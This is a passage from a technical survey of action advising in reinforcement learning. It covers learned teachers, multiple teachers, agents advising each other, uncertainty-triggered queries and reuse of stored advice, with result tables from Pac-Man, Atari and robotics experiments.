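The student can also miss problems that a person would notice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, a language-model agent that writes software and can stop to ask its user questions. Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

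A student could instead learn from the teacher which states are dangerous. Amir and colleagues suggested that it might do so by noticing which of its queries the teacher answered and which it declined. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, built something close to this for students that learn by imitation, without rewards:

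1. An expert watches the student's first two attempts at the task and takes over whenever the student's action is too different from its own.
2. The student learns to predict whether the expert would step in. It trains towards a score of +1 for its own actions that differed too much from the expert's, and −1 for the expert's actions.
3. An update similar to Q-learning passes these scores back to earlier states, so the student can ask before it makes the mistake.
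4. From then on, the student asks when its score is higher than about 95% of the scores for states in which it acted alone.

After 2,000 steps of the expert's attention in a driving simulator, the trained students completed 82% of their test drives. Two methods based mainly on uncertainty, in which the student asks for help when several copies of its network disagree, reached 58% and 60%. In the first, ThriftyDAgger, the student also asks when it predicts that the task is likely to fail, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). Cai and colleagues show a case in which the car ahead swerved suddenly and disagreement between the copies gave no warning.

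Their expert was a program that they assumed was always right, so the method might work less well with human experts. The expert also has to watch every step of the first two attempts, and only after that does the method reduce how much they have to watch.

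## 2014 to 2025: learned timing, several teachers, and agents that advise each other

Cai and colleagues' student learned from experience when to ask for help. A teacher can also learn when to give it. Unlike a teacher that follows Torrey and Taylor's fixed rules, it can find out whether waiting works better.

### A teacher with its own states and rewards

Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng (2014), in *Teacher-Student Framework*, treated teaching itself as a reinforcement learning task. As Fachantidis and colleagues describe the method, the teacher's state consists of the student's current state, the action the student intends to take, the remaining budget, and the number of the student's current training episode. The teacher can either advise or stay silent. Its reward is a modified version of the student's reward, with a bonus when the student reaches its goal in few steps.

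Because the state includes the budget, the teacher can learn to save advice. Suppose it has one piece of advice left. Using it now would gain the student 210 points, but there is a 50% chance of a later state where it would gain 450. Saving it is worth 225 points on average, so the teacher should wait.

In Mountain Car, the learned teacher did better than Torrey and Taylor's rules, but Zimmer and colleagues tested it only there and designed the bonus for that task. The method also needs a lot of training, because each episode for the teacher spans a student's entire training run. A teacher that practises on 500 students, each of which trains for 1,000 episodes, has to watch 500,000 student episodes.

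Teaching is also harder to learn than an ordinary task because the student keeps changing. The same advice in the same state may help a lot in the student's tenth episode and not at all in its five-hundredth. The episode number is only a rough guide to what the student knows, because some students learn faster than others. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) replaces the episode number with a description of the student that the teacher learns from the student's responses to various inputs. The teacher also gets extra reward for the student's progress, which helps the teacher learn faster.

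### Constrained exploitation

Fachantidis and colleagues wanted a learned teacher that worked in any task, needed less training and didn't require students to announce their actions. They began by observing that a teacher can act through a student that always obeys. The teacher exploits what it knows by giving advice and lets the student explore by staying silent.

A teacher with a budget can exploit its knowledge only a limited number of times, so it has to decide when to do so. Fachantidis and colleagues call this problem *constrained exploitation*. It differs from the problem of an ordinary learner, which can exploit its knowledge without limit and has to decide when to explore. In their example, a robot is in a 10 by 10 grid with a goal and one square that damages it. A human operator can take over by remote control only a few times and has to choose in which states to do so.

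Their algorithm, Q-Teaching, gives the teacher a reward each time it advises:

reward = Q(s, advised action) − Q(s, comparison action)

Both values come from the teacher's own table. One version uses the student's intended action for comparison, and the other uses the worst available action, which makes the reward equal to the state's importance. The teacher gets no reward for staying silent. Fachantidis and colleagues had also tried rewarding silence, but there were so many more silent steps than advised ones that the teacher learned poorly. A teaching session ends when the budget runs out or when the student should have finished learning, so the teacher doesn't have to watch the rest of the student's training.

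They trained each teacher for 500 sessions in Pac-Man. The table gives students' average scores per episode, and the last column gives the average session length with each of the two kinds of student.

| Method | Student announces its action | Student with 16 features | Student with 7 features | Student episodes per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 | 1,000 |
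| Q-Teaching, compared with worst action | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 | 42 and 28 |
| Q-Teaching, compared with student's action | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 | 25 and 22 |
| Q-Teaching, compared with worst action | No | 2,048 | 3,116 | 18 and 23 |

The learned teachers did not clearly improve on the fixed rules. Mistake correcting ranked in the middle of the learned methods with the 16-feature student, but scored significantly higher than all of them with the 7-feature student. When students didn't announce their actions, Q-Teaching and importance advising did not differ significantly.

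Q-Teaching removes the need to find a threshold, which for mistake correcting was 100 with one student and 200 with the other. But training the teacher for 500 sessions with the 16-feature student takes between 9,000 and 21,000 episodes, and that student needs only about 500 episodes to learn alone. Even if advice halved that number, the teacher would have to help between 36 and 84 students to save as many episodes as its own training used.

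The version of the teacher that compared its advice with the student's own action did worse than Fachantidis and colleagues had expected. Its reward for the same advice shrank as the student improved, so the teacher was learning from a reward that kept changing. Fachantidis and colleagues think this version would need much more training.

### Good players and good teachers

A teacher also needs good advice to give. Most researchers chose the agent that scored highest on its own as the teacher, but Fachantidis and colleagues found that this agent isn't always the best teacher.

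They trained six Pac-Man players. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors, and the sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and instead compares each reward with the long-run average. Each played 500 games alone. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of a player's scores divided by their mean, so a low value means the player scores consistently.

| Player | Average score | Coefficient of variation |
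|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount 0.9 | 3,634 | 0.33 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.05 | 2,754 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.2 | 2,668 | 0.47 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.999 | 2,608 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.6 | 2,585 | 0.48 |
| R-learning | 2,493 | 0.28 |

Each player then taught five kinds of student, giving one piece of advice every four steps until it had given 1,000. The two most consistent players were the most helpful teachers, although they ranked fourth and last as players. The R-learning teacher improved every kind of student. One of the less consistent teachers, with a discount factor of 0.2, made students with the same discount factor significantly worse.

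A likely reason is that the student chooses its own moves between pieces of advice. A daring player might enter a corridor with ghosts at both ends because it can reach a power pellet in four moves. If it advises only the first move, the student may turn back and get caught. A consistent player's moves are more likely to turn out well whatever the student does next.

The results from the six players don't show whether consistency itself makes a better teacher, because the two consistent players also gave the most weight to distant rewards. Fachantidis and colleagues therefore trained 30 players with identical settings, which differed only through chance, and had each teach one kind of student. A student's score had a correlation of −0.3 with its teacher's coefficient of variation, which was statistically significant, and 0.3 with its teacher's average score, which was just short of significance.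 Each measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in student scores, and the two overlap, since the coefficient of variation falls when the average rises. The results support judging teachers by both consistency and average score, rather than by consistency alone.

### What several teachers can guarantee

A student might consult several teachers if no single one is reliable. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) analyses such a student and derives a limit on its regret. In each new state, every teacher recommends an action, and the student stores the one with the most votes. The stored actions form the policy of a single "grand teacher".

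Voting helps if teachers are usually right and make different mistakes. With two actions to choose from and three independent teachers that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Teachers that make the same mistake will outvote one that doesn't.

The student trains in rounds. In each round it follows the grand teacher with a certain weight and its own policy otherwise, and then computes a new policy from everything it has seen. The teacher's weight shrinks from round to round, so even a student with bad teachers can eventually learn the best policy. With high probability, its regret compared with that policy is at most a constant times

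(1 − β + ρβ) × H × |S| × √( |A| × T × log(|A|T/δ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of steps, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and H is an upper limit on how much the starting state can affect total reward. The first factor describes the effect of advice, where β is the weight on the teacher and ρ is the teacher's regret divided by the regret of a student learning alone. If β is 0.4 and the teacher has a quarter of the student's regret, the factor is 0.7, so the limit is 30% lower than without advice. With the same β, if the teacher has three times the student's regret, the factor is 1.8.

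Zhan and colleagues conclude that good teachers help and bad ones hurt. Their theorem supports this less firmly than it seems to, because β is the smallest weight the teacher has in any round. In their experiments, the weight halved each round, from 0.5 to about 0.001 in the tenth. Even for a perfect teacher, the factor is then 0.999, which guarantees almost no improvement. For a bad teacher, the proof would need the largest weight instead, which changes the factor from 1.002 to 2 when ρ is 3. A higher limit also doesn't prove that the student does worse.

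The experiments are better evidence that bad advice can do harm. In three simple tasks, including a grid with four rooms, each student had ten teachers. Students with perfect teachers followed the best policy from the start. Students whose teachers advised at random or always recommended the worst action did worse than students without advice, but still learned the best policy in the end. A rival method that could only choose among its teachers' policies learned nothing when all its teachers were very poor.

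A good teacher can also become a bad one as training continues, even if the teacher doesn't change. If a fixed teacher loses 0.1 points per step compared with the best policy, its regret is 100 after 1,000 steps and 10,000 after 100,000. The regret of a student learning alone grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If it is 316 after 1,000 steps, it will be about 3,160 after 100,000. ρ therefore rises from about 0.3 to 3, which is a good reason to reduce advice over time.

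Zhan and colleagues also give a condition for when a teacher from another task does harm. It does harm if the reward it loses by changing tasks is greater than the difference between its old reward and what the student's own policy earns in the new task. If the teacher earned 100 in its old task and earns 60 in the new one, and the student's own policy earns 70 there, the teacher has lost 40 and the difference is 30. This amounts to checking whether 60 is less than 70, and finding the 60 requires running the teacher in the new task, which they acknowledge usually takes a lot of resources.

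The guarantee has two demanding conditions. Each teacher needs a budget large enough to give advice once in every state, which isn't feasible in a game like Pac-Man. The task must also be "weakly communicating", which means that the student can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it always eventually leaves for good. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to tasks with traps, such as "Heaven or Hell", where there is no way back from Hell.

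### A student that kept choosing a low-reward teacher

A student could also learn which teacher to consult, instead of combining their advice. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) gave a student in a 10 by 10 grid a choice of five teachers. All five had learned to reach the same corner, but with different rewards. The "high reward" teacher had earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step. The "conservative" teacher had earned 5 and lost 0.05. The student always consulted the teacher with the highest running total of reward.

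Mesto and Cruz varied how often a teacher was available and how often its advice was correct, setting each at five levels from 20% to 100%. Incorrect advice was always the worst possible action. They ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times. Students chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.49% of the time, and the pattern held in 24 of the 25 combinations.

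Mesto and Cruz see this as a preference for consistency over reward that nobody programmed, and suggest that it could make robots safer. But the student's selection rule takes no account of consistency. Mesto and Cruz explain that students fail often at first, so teachers with small step penalties give better totals and the student keeps returning to them. That can't be the whole explanation, because another teacher had a smaller penalty, 0.01 per step, and a larger goal reward, 10. An 18-step trip across the grid earns 9.83 points under its scheme and 4.15 under the conservative teacher's. Taking 100 steps without reaching the goal earns −1 and −5, before any penalty for running out of time. The students should have preferred this teacher in both cases, but they chose it and two others a combined 5.35% of the time.

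The teachers had also trained from different starting squares and with different amounts of random exploration, so something other than their rewards may explain the result. Mesto and Cruz report how often students chose each teacher but not how well the students performed as a result. The experiment shows that a student that relies on running totals can settle on one teacher for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Because the grid contained nothing to be cautious about, the experiment can't show whether students are cautious.

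A second experiment measured the harm from bad advice more directly. The goal moved every 10 episodes, and the student consulted a teacher that specialised in the current goal.

| Teacher available | Advice correct | Average reward | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 20% | 20% | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 9.23 | 85.0% |

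Mesto and Cruz report that teaching failed unless availability and accuracy were both at least 60%. The next level down was 40%, so the real thresholds could be anywhere in between. The accuracy threshold probably depends on how they defined a mistake. If wrong advice is the worst action, which in an open grid is usually a step away from the goal, a student that follows advice at every step advances 0.2 squares per move on average when 60% of the advice is correct, and goes backwards by the same amount when 40% is correct. If wrong advice were a random move instead, a student with 40% correct advice would still advance by about 0.4 squares per move. The 60% figure therefore shouldn't serve as a general standard for teachers.

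### Agents that learn together

The teachers described so far had all finished learning before they began to teach. When several agents learn a task together, none of them is an expert, but one may already know a situation that is new to another. In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017) let such agents advise each other. Each agent has one budget for receiving advice and another for giving it, so a single knowledgeable agent doesn't have to answer everyone's queries.

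An agent that is unsure what to do sends a query to all the others it can reach. Those that are confident in that state reply, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. In the simpler version of the method, both decisions depend on how many times an agent has visited the state, n:

probability of asking = 1.5^(−√n)

probability of answering = 1 − 1.5^(−log₂ n)

| Visits to the state | Chance of asking | Chance of answering |
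|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% |
| 16 | 20% | 80% |
| 100 | 2% | 93% |

In the second version, an agent also considers state importance when deciding whether to answer. It multiplies √n by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, so it mostly answers when it has been in the state often and has found that the choice of action matters there. The two agents don't compare their experience in either version, so an agent with four visits may take advice from one with two.

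In the test, three simulated footballers learned to score against a goalkeeper that used the strategy of a former world champion team. They received 1 point for a goal and lost 1 when the keeper caught the ball or it left the field. Each budget was 1,000, and training lasted 5,000 episodes. From episode 1,400 onwards, the team using the second version scored in significantly more of its attempts than a team without advice. It used less than 40% of its budget. The first version helped less consistently. Both took a long time to show a benefit, given that they were meant to speed up learning.

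Importance advising made the team significantly worse between about episodes 100 and 750, by which time the budget was gone. This happened because a gap between Q-values means little while the teacher is still learning. If a player scores once from a lucky long shot, a learning rate of 0.1 raises its value for shooting from 0 to 0.1, while the values of its other actions stay at 0. That gap is ten times the threshold of 0.01 that da Silva and colleagues used, so the player starts advising its teammates to try long shots. With their own method, a player that has visited a state only once never answers requests for advice there in the first version, and answers only 9% of the time in the second.

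Mistake correcting, which had worked best with expert teachers, did even more damage here. The budget lasted longer, but the players were often wrong about what counted as a mistake. The team fell significantly behind after episode 2,700 and finished at a lower level. Adding one player with previous training didn't solve the problem, because the two beginners still gave poor advice.

### Why advice goes stale

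Advice between learners can be right when an agent gives it and wrong later. An agent playing football should shoot rather than pass if none of its teammates can score yet. Once a teammate has learned to score, passing may be better, even from the same position. The agent's Q-values still reflect the teammate's old behaviour until the agent has tried passing again several times. Its count of visits to a state doesn't show that the Q-values are out of date, because the count never goes down. An agent that has visited a state 100 times answers 93% of queries about it, even if all those visits took place before its teammates improved. Da Silva and colleagues themselves call the count a very coarse measure.

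Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced such formulas with learned rules. Each agent learns one policy for the task, one for when to ask for advice and one for what to answer. The asking policy uses the student's observation and Q-values. The answering policy also uses the teacher's Q-values for the same situation. It can recommend any action, including one the teacher wouldn't take itself, or decline to advise. For example, a teacher might suggest an action that neither agent has tried much, because the student would learn from it.

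Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn the task from scratch with the help of their current advising policies. In the second, they improve those policies, using a reward that measures how much the advised agent learned. The task's own reward would be misleading, because a teacher could earn it by telling a student to take the last step to a goal that the student was about to reach anyway.

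Advice can then keep up with changes, because the teacher sees the student's current Q-values each time. Omidshafiei and colleagues report that their agents learned significantly faster than with earlier methods and learned to coordinate in tasks where those methods failed. However, the agents have to reveal their Q-values, which Torrey and Taylor's framework did not require. They also relearn the task from scratch in every round, repeating all their early mistakes, which might destroy a real robot.

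### A teacher from another task

Advice can also be out of date because the teacher learned a different task. In *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (Campbell, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the teacher checks for this before it advises. It has an estimate from its old task of the total future reward it can expect from each state, and it updates a copy of this estimate with the rewards the student receives in the new task. If the two estimates for the current state differ by no more than a threshold ε, the teacher assumes that its policy still works there and gives advice. It gives no advice for an initial period while it updates the copy, and afterwards advises with a probability that shrinks over time.

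In one test, the teacher had learned to reach a goal in a building with four rooms and no doors. The student's building had a locked door, so the student had to fetch a key first. Before the student had the key, the teacher often preferred to move towards the door, but its two estimates differed there, so it gave no advice. Its advice became useful again once the student was through the door. These students earned 66% more reward than students without a teacher. Students whose advice faded over time but wasn't checked earned 48% more than those without a teacher. Students who received advice at every step, with no fading, never learned a useful policy.

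Campbell and colleagues also used a teacher trained on the Atari game *Air Raid* to advise students in ten other games. They compared these students' rewards with those of students without a teacher.

| Method | Games improved | Worst result | Median | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading advice with the check | 9 of 10 | −10% | +4.6% | +99% |
| Fading advice without it | 7 of 10 | −48% | +5.4% | +93% |

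The check's main benefit was preventing harm, since the typical gain was slightly smaller with it than without it. Each game had only four runs, and Campbell and colleagues reported the best result from up to three values of ε, which favours their method. The threshold mattered in some games. In *Centipede*, reward dropped sharply as soon as the teacher began to advise when the threshold was high.

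The check depends on what the student has already experienced. The second estimate starts as a copy of the first, so the two agree wherever the student hasn't been in the new task, unless learning from similar states has changed the second estimate there. The teacher therefore tends to treat its advice as most reliable where it has the least evidence about the new task. If the new building had a pit where the old one had solid floor, both estimates would still rate that spot as safe. The teacher would advise the student to walk across it, and would lower the second estimate only after the student had fallen in. Deng and colleagues' test, which withholds advice in states unlike those the teacher trained on, would prevent this only if the pit looked different from the floor.

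## 2019 to 2026: deep learners that ask when uncertain and reuse the answers

A student that knows where it lacks experience can ask for help before acting there. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa's football-playing agents measured their experience by counting their visits to each state, which works only if states recur. Deep reinforcement learners, which estimate Q-values with large neural networks, often take whole images as input, and an agent playing Atari may never see exactly the same screens twice. Nearly every count would be 0, so an agent relying on counts would ask for help in almost every state.

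A count of visits would also be a poor guide to what a network has learned. Each correction to a network changes its output for similar inputs too, so the student may have learned what to do in a state it has never visited. The student needs an estimate of what its network has not yet learned, which a teacher without access to that network can't provide. This helped to revive student-initiated asking, which became the usual form of action advising for deep learners.

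### Measuring novelty with two networks

İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count with *random network distillation*, a technique other researchers had developed to encourage exploration. Each agent has two extra networks. The target network has random weights that never change and turns each state into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network learns to produce the same numbers, but trains only on the states the agent itself is learning from. Its error shrinks for those states and similar ones, and stays large for the rest.

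Suppose the target network turns a state into the single number 5. The predictor at first gives 1, so the squared error is 16. After training on similar states, it gives 4, and the error is 1. In the experiments, an agent asked for advice if its error was above 10 and answered other agents' queries if its error was below 3. Between 3 and 10, it did neither. The error measures how far a state is from past experience, as did the distance tests that kept earlier robots out of danger, but nobody has to define the distance by hand.

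Three agents had to cover three landmarks on a 10 by 10 grid. In one team, the agents had trained for different lengths of time, and advice raised the area under the learning curve by at most 2%, which was not significant. In the other, each agent had learned a different layout of the grid, so each knew something the others didn't, and advice raised the area by up to 7%. An unlimited budget worked no better than a budget of 10,000 pieces of advice, because by the time the agents had used that many, their errors were too low for them to ask for more. When agents also checked that a state was important before answering, most of the gain disappeared.

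### Asking when several estimates disagree

Novelty doesn't show whether the student is unsure what its actions are worth. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, estimated this more directly. Their method, Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), gives the student's network several output layers, called *heads*, each of which makes its own estimate of every Q-value. The heads start with different random weights and can train on different random selections of the student's experience. They should therefore disagree at first and converge as the student learns, which makes their disagreement an estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

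u(s) = average over all actions a of var( Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a) )

Here Q₁ to Q_h are the estimates of the h heads, and var is their variance, the average squared distance from their mean. The student asks for advice when u(s) is above a threshold and some budget remains. Otherwise it acts and explores as usual, using the mean of the heads' estimates as its Q-value.

Suppose a student has three heads and two actions:

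| Action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.027 |
| Right | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.240 |

The average variance is about 0.133, above the thresholds of 0.11 and 0.1 used in the two experiments, so the student asks. Clouse's student would also ask here, because the two means are equal. If every head later estimates the value of both actions at exactly 1.0, the variance is zero and the RCMP student stops asking. This avoids the endless queries that Clouse's rule produced in mazes.

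In the first experiment, students with five heads had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 1 point. A student that fell into a hole lost 1 point, and the episode ended. On any square next to a hole, the student had a 25% chance of falling in, whatever it did. The teacher followed the best possible policy and could give advice on up to 700 steps over 1,000 episodes. Once a student became uncertain enough to ask, the teacher advised it until the episode ended.

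RCMP did better than no advice or advice at random moments, and it tied with importance advising without needing a teacher that watched every step. The RCMP student stopped asking before its budget ran out, while the other two advised students used their whole budgets.

In Pong, the teacher was a trained program that had won a game 21–0, and students trained for 3 million steps. RCMP did better than all the alternatives, again with less advice, although its lead over students without advice appeared only after about a million steps. The evidence is weaker than for the grid because there were 20 runs instead of 200. The Pong students also used an algorithm that estimates one value per state, so their heads gave different estimates of how good a position was, not of how good particular moves were.

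A student gains nothing by leaving part of a fixed advice budget unused. Asking less is an advantage only if the teacher's time is valuable, and later work accounts for this by penalising each query.

The grid was a limited test of safety because falling into a hole only ended the episode, and Da Silva and colleagues didn't report how many students fell during training. Without resets, a student that first asked for advice next to a hole would have asked too late, because no advice could remove the 25% risk of falling in from there.

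Averaging over actions can also hide uncertainty about a single move. If the heads agree on three moves and disagree about the fourth with a variance of 0.4, the average is 0.1, just under the grid's threshold, so the student doesn't ask, even if the fourth move leads into a trap.

### When the teacher arrives late

A student's values can settle on a poor policy. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) considered a teacher that becomes available only partway through training, perhaps because of a communication fault. By then, a student that asks only when it is uncertain, or when a state is new, may have stopped asking, in which case it ignores the teacher and stays mediocre.

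They solved this by training the predictor network only on states in which the student had received advice. The predictor's error then shows whether the teacher has already helped in similar states, regardless of how often the student has visited them alone. Even after a million steps without a teacher, every state still counts as new, so the student asks as soon as the teacher appears. The predictor trains on one state at a time and partly forgets earlier ones, so the student occasionally asks about them again.

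This also dealt with a delay that experience replay causes in most deep learners. A student that stores 500,000 steps in memory and draws 32 of them at random every four steps will train on any particular step once every 62,500 steps on average. Its uncertainty about a state hardly changes until it has trained on that state several times, so it may ask for the same advice repeatedly.

Ilhan and colleagues report that the method matched the best earlier ones in a small grid and five simplified Atari games, and did significantly better in situations where those methods tend to fail. The drawback is that a student will still use up advice in states it has already mastered on its own.

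### Why early advising is hard to beat

Da Silva and colleagues didn't compare RCMP with early advising, although this simple schedule works well for deep learners. A deep Q-learner's training targets include its own estimates of later states, which are noise at the start. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that good early experience with real rewards makes these targets more stable.

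Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison in five Atari games, with ten runs of each method. They estimated the student's uncertainty with *dropout*, which switches off a random part of a network each time it processes a state. A wide spread in the outputs over 100 passes suggests high uncertainty. To avoid disturbing the student's own network, they trained a second one alongside it and applied dropout only to the second.

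Students that asked when they were uncertain learned no faster than students with early advising. In Seaquest, for example, their average scores over all of training were 3,739 and 3,740. None of the five differences was larger than chance would explain.

The threshold may partly explain this. Sahir and colleagues' students asked whenever they were more uncertain than in 70% of recent states, so they asked on about 30% of steps, however much they knew overall. At that rate, a student with a budget of 25,000 would use up its advice in about 83,000 steps, under 2% of a training run of 5 million. The result would be similar to early advising.

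### Keeping the answers

Most students in this literature follow a piece of advice once and don't store it. In the ten-move example, a student that stored its teacher's answers would need the teacher for only the first of its twenty trips.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, let students do this with a table of states and advised actions. They were concerned about tasks with a lot of chance in them. A footballer who follows a coach's advice to shoot may miss the first time and then give up on a good idea. They tried three rules for repeating advice in the same state:

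- repeat it as long as the action's Q-value keeps rising by more than a set amount
- repeat it a fixed number of times
- repeat it with a probability that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a constant ρ after each use

In a version of the game Super Mario, a trained teacher advised a beginner over 50,000 episodes. Students without advice averaged 1,286 points per episode, and students that used each piece of advice once averaged 1,239. Those that repeated each piece five times averaged 1,538, and the best of those that reused advice with a fading probability averaged 1,520. Both groups that reused advice spent less of their budget, because they didn't ask when they already had an answer.

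Repeating advice for too long hurt performance when the teachers were themselves beginners. In simulated football, players that learned alone scored in 59.9% of test episodes on average over training. With ρ at 0.8, they scored in 64.0%, but with ρ at 0.99 they scored in only 56.2%. After ten uses of the same advice, the probability of repeating it is 11% with ρ at 0.8 and 90% with ρ at 0.99, so players with the higher setting rarely tried anything else. In another task, in which four predators had to surround their prey, 0.99 was the best of three settings. Zhu and colleagues' results therefore support fading the advice out, but not at any particular speed.

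### A copy of the teacher

Like a visit count, a table of exact states is useless for Atari screens. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaced the table with a network trained on the stored answers to predict the teacher's advice. The student can use this network in states where the teacher has never given advice. It measures the network's uncertainty with dropout and follows the predicted advice only if the uncertainty is low.

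Students used their 10,000 pieces of advice at the start and then trained the copy. They followed the copy in about half their episodes, and only on steps where they would otherwise have acted at random. This restriction matters because a student that never acts on its own value estimates doesn't discover which are too high.

The table compares these students with others over 3 million steps. The last two columns show how often students followed the copy and how often the copy gave the same answer as the teacher. The experimenters recorded the teacher's answers for this comparison without showing them to the student.

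| Game | Final score, no advice | Final score, early advising | Final score with copy | Times followed | Copy agreed with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,198 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 104,770 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 72,581 | 68% |

Each piece of advice therefore led to between seven and ten further uses. In Enduro, the final scores were close with and without the copy, but the copy raised the area under the learning curve by 27% over early advising alone. With only three runs per method, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

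The copy helped even though it disagreed with the teacher almost half the time. It replaced random moves, which would probably have disagreed more often. Some of the disagreements may also have been harmless, since several actions can be about equally good. Neither explanation would apply where one wrong move leads into a trap.

*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* also used the copy to decide when to ask. In its method, AIR, the student asks the real teacher when the copy is uncertain and may follow the copy otherwise. Unlike an RCMP student, which asks when it doesn't know what its actions are worth, an AIR student asks when it doesn't know what the teacher would say. AIR's rule resembles Chernova and Veloso's confidence test, and it means the student would still query a teacher who arrived late.

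AIR also sets its own threshold. The student takes the stored states where the copy correctly reproduces the teacher's advice, and picks the threshold that classifies 90% of them as known. It then reuses advice for much longer, in half of its episodes at first and in a tenth after 2 million steps. It also no longer limits reuse to replacing random moves.

Reusing advice for longer helped most. In Q*bert, this change alone raised the final score from 2,359 to 3,764. With an advice budget of 25,000 over 5 million steps, the full method finished with a higher score than its teacher in three of five games, and its copy of the teacher chose the same action as the teacher between 74% and 95% of the time.

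Sahir and colleagues then combined the two kinds of uncertainty. Their student asked the teacher when it was uncertain itself, and followed the copy when the copy was confident. These are the average scores over the whole of training:

| Game | No advice | Early advising | Ask when uncertain, no reuse | AIR | Ask when uncertain, with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 820 | 832 | 822 |
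| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 874 | 1,163 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 3,739 | 4,006 | 4,047 |

Sahir and colleagues had expected the combination to beat AIR, but the differences between the two were not significant. Reusing advice made a clear difference in Pong and Freeway, while the choice of when to ask made hardly any. How a student uses advice seems to affect its learning speed more than when it asks.

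Advice generally helps, but Q*bert is an exception. Students without advice had the best average score there because every advised student learned more slowly at first. Students that reused advice overtook them by the end, finishing at around 3,500 points or more against 2,679, but students with early advising finished at 2,054. Neither paper explains why Q*bert is different.

### States that only look alike

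A student that applies old advice to new states has to decide which states are similar enough, and if it decides wrongly, it follows advice meant for a different situation. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) studied this problem in *persistent advising*, some researchers' term for storing advice and reusing it later. In an earlier version, the student sorted states into a few clusters and applied advice from one state to the whole cluster. For a household robot with a camera, each state consisted of 12,288 numbers, and the standard method for choosing the number of clusters gave four.

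Liang and Cruz trained an encoder, a network that turns the last 16 states into a short code. It learned to predict a trained teacher's actions from recordings of that teacher, so situations in which the teacher acts alike should get similar codes. When the student has no fresh advice, it looks for stored codes close to its current one and takes the five best matches. If their actions agree well enough, it follows the majority or, for actions that are quantities, the average. It does so with a probability that starts at 80% and falls over time.

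They tested students on balancing a pole on a cart, with either two possible pushes or a continuous range of force, and on walking with a simulated four-legged robot, with full or partial information about its movement. The teacher gave advice on half of all steps without being asked. The table shows how often, on average, students using one of two encoders reused advice. The other encoder performed similarly.

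| How the student matched states | Pole, two pushes | Pole, any force | Walking | Walking, partial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |

Exact matching almost never found anything to reuse, confirming that tables don't work for such tasks. Clustering led to the most reuse in the walking task, but it sorted every posture of the robot into just two clusters.

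Students with an encoder learned fastest early in training in all four tasks. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of this gain may come from the teacher recordings, which gave the encoder extra information about how to act. Later in training, poorly matched advice could hurt students' performance. It lowered their rewards in the pole task with continuous force. In the walking task, students with a looser standard of similarity improved faster at first but never settled on a good policy.

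Averaging adds the risk that two good actions can combine into a bad one, which Rosenstein and Barto's robot arm also faced. The check for agreement reduces this risk, but it can't detect bad advice or five matches that all come from the wrong kind of situation. When the teacher was right only 90% of the time, the encoder didn't correct the errors, and a student that stores a wrong answer can repeat it many times.

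The method may be least reliable in dangerous states. A skilled teacher rarely enters them, so recordings of its play contain few examples. An encoder trained on those recordings has little data for distinguishing a state next to a trap from a harmless one that looks similar.

### How reliable the uncertainty estimates are

These methods all depend on an estimate of uncertainty, but few researchers checked whether one kind of estimate was better than another. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, compared three within the RCMP scheme:

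- an *ensemble* of separate networks, which works like RCMP's heads
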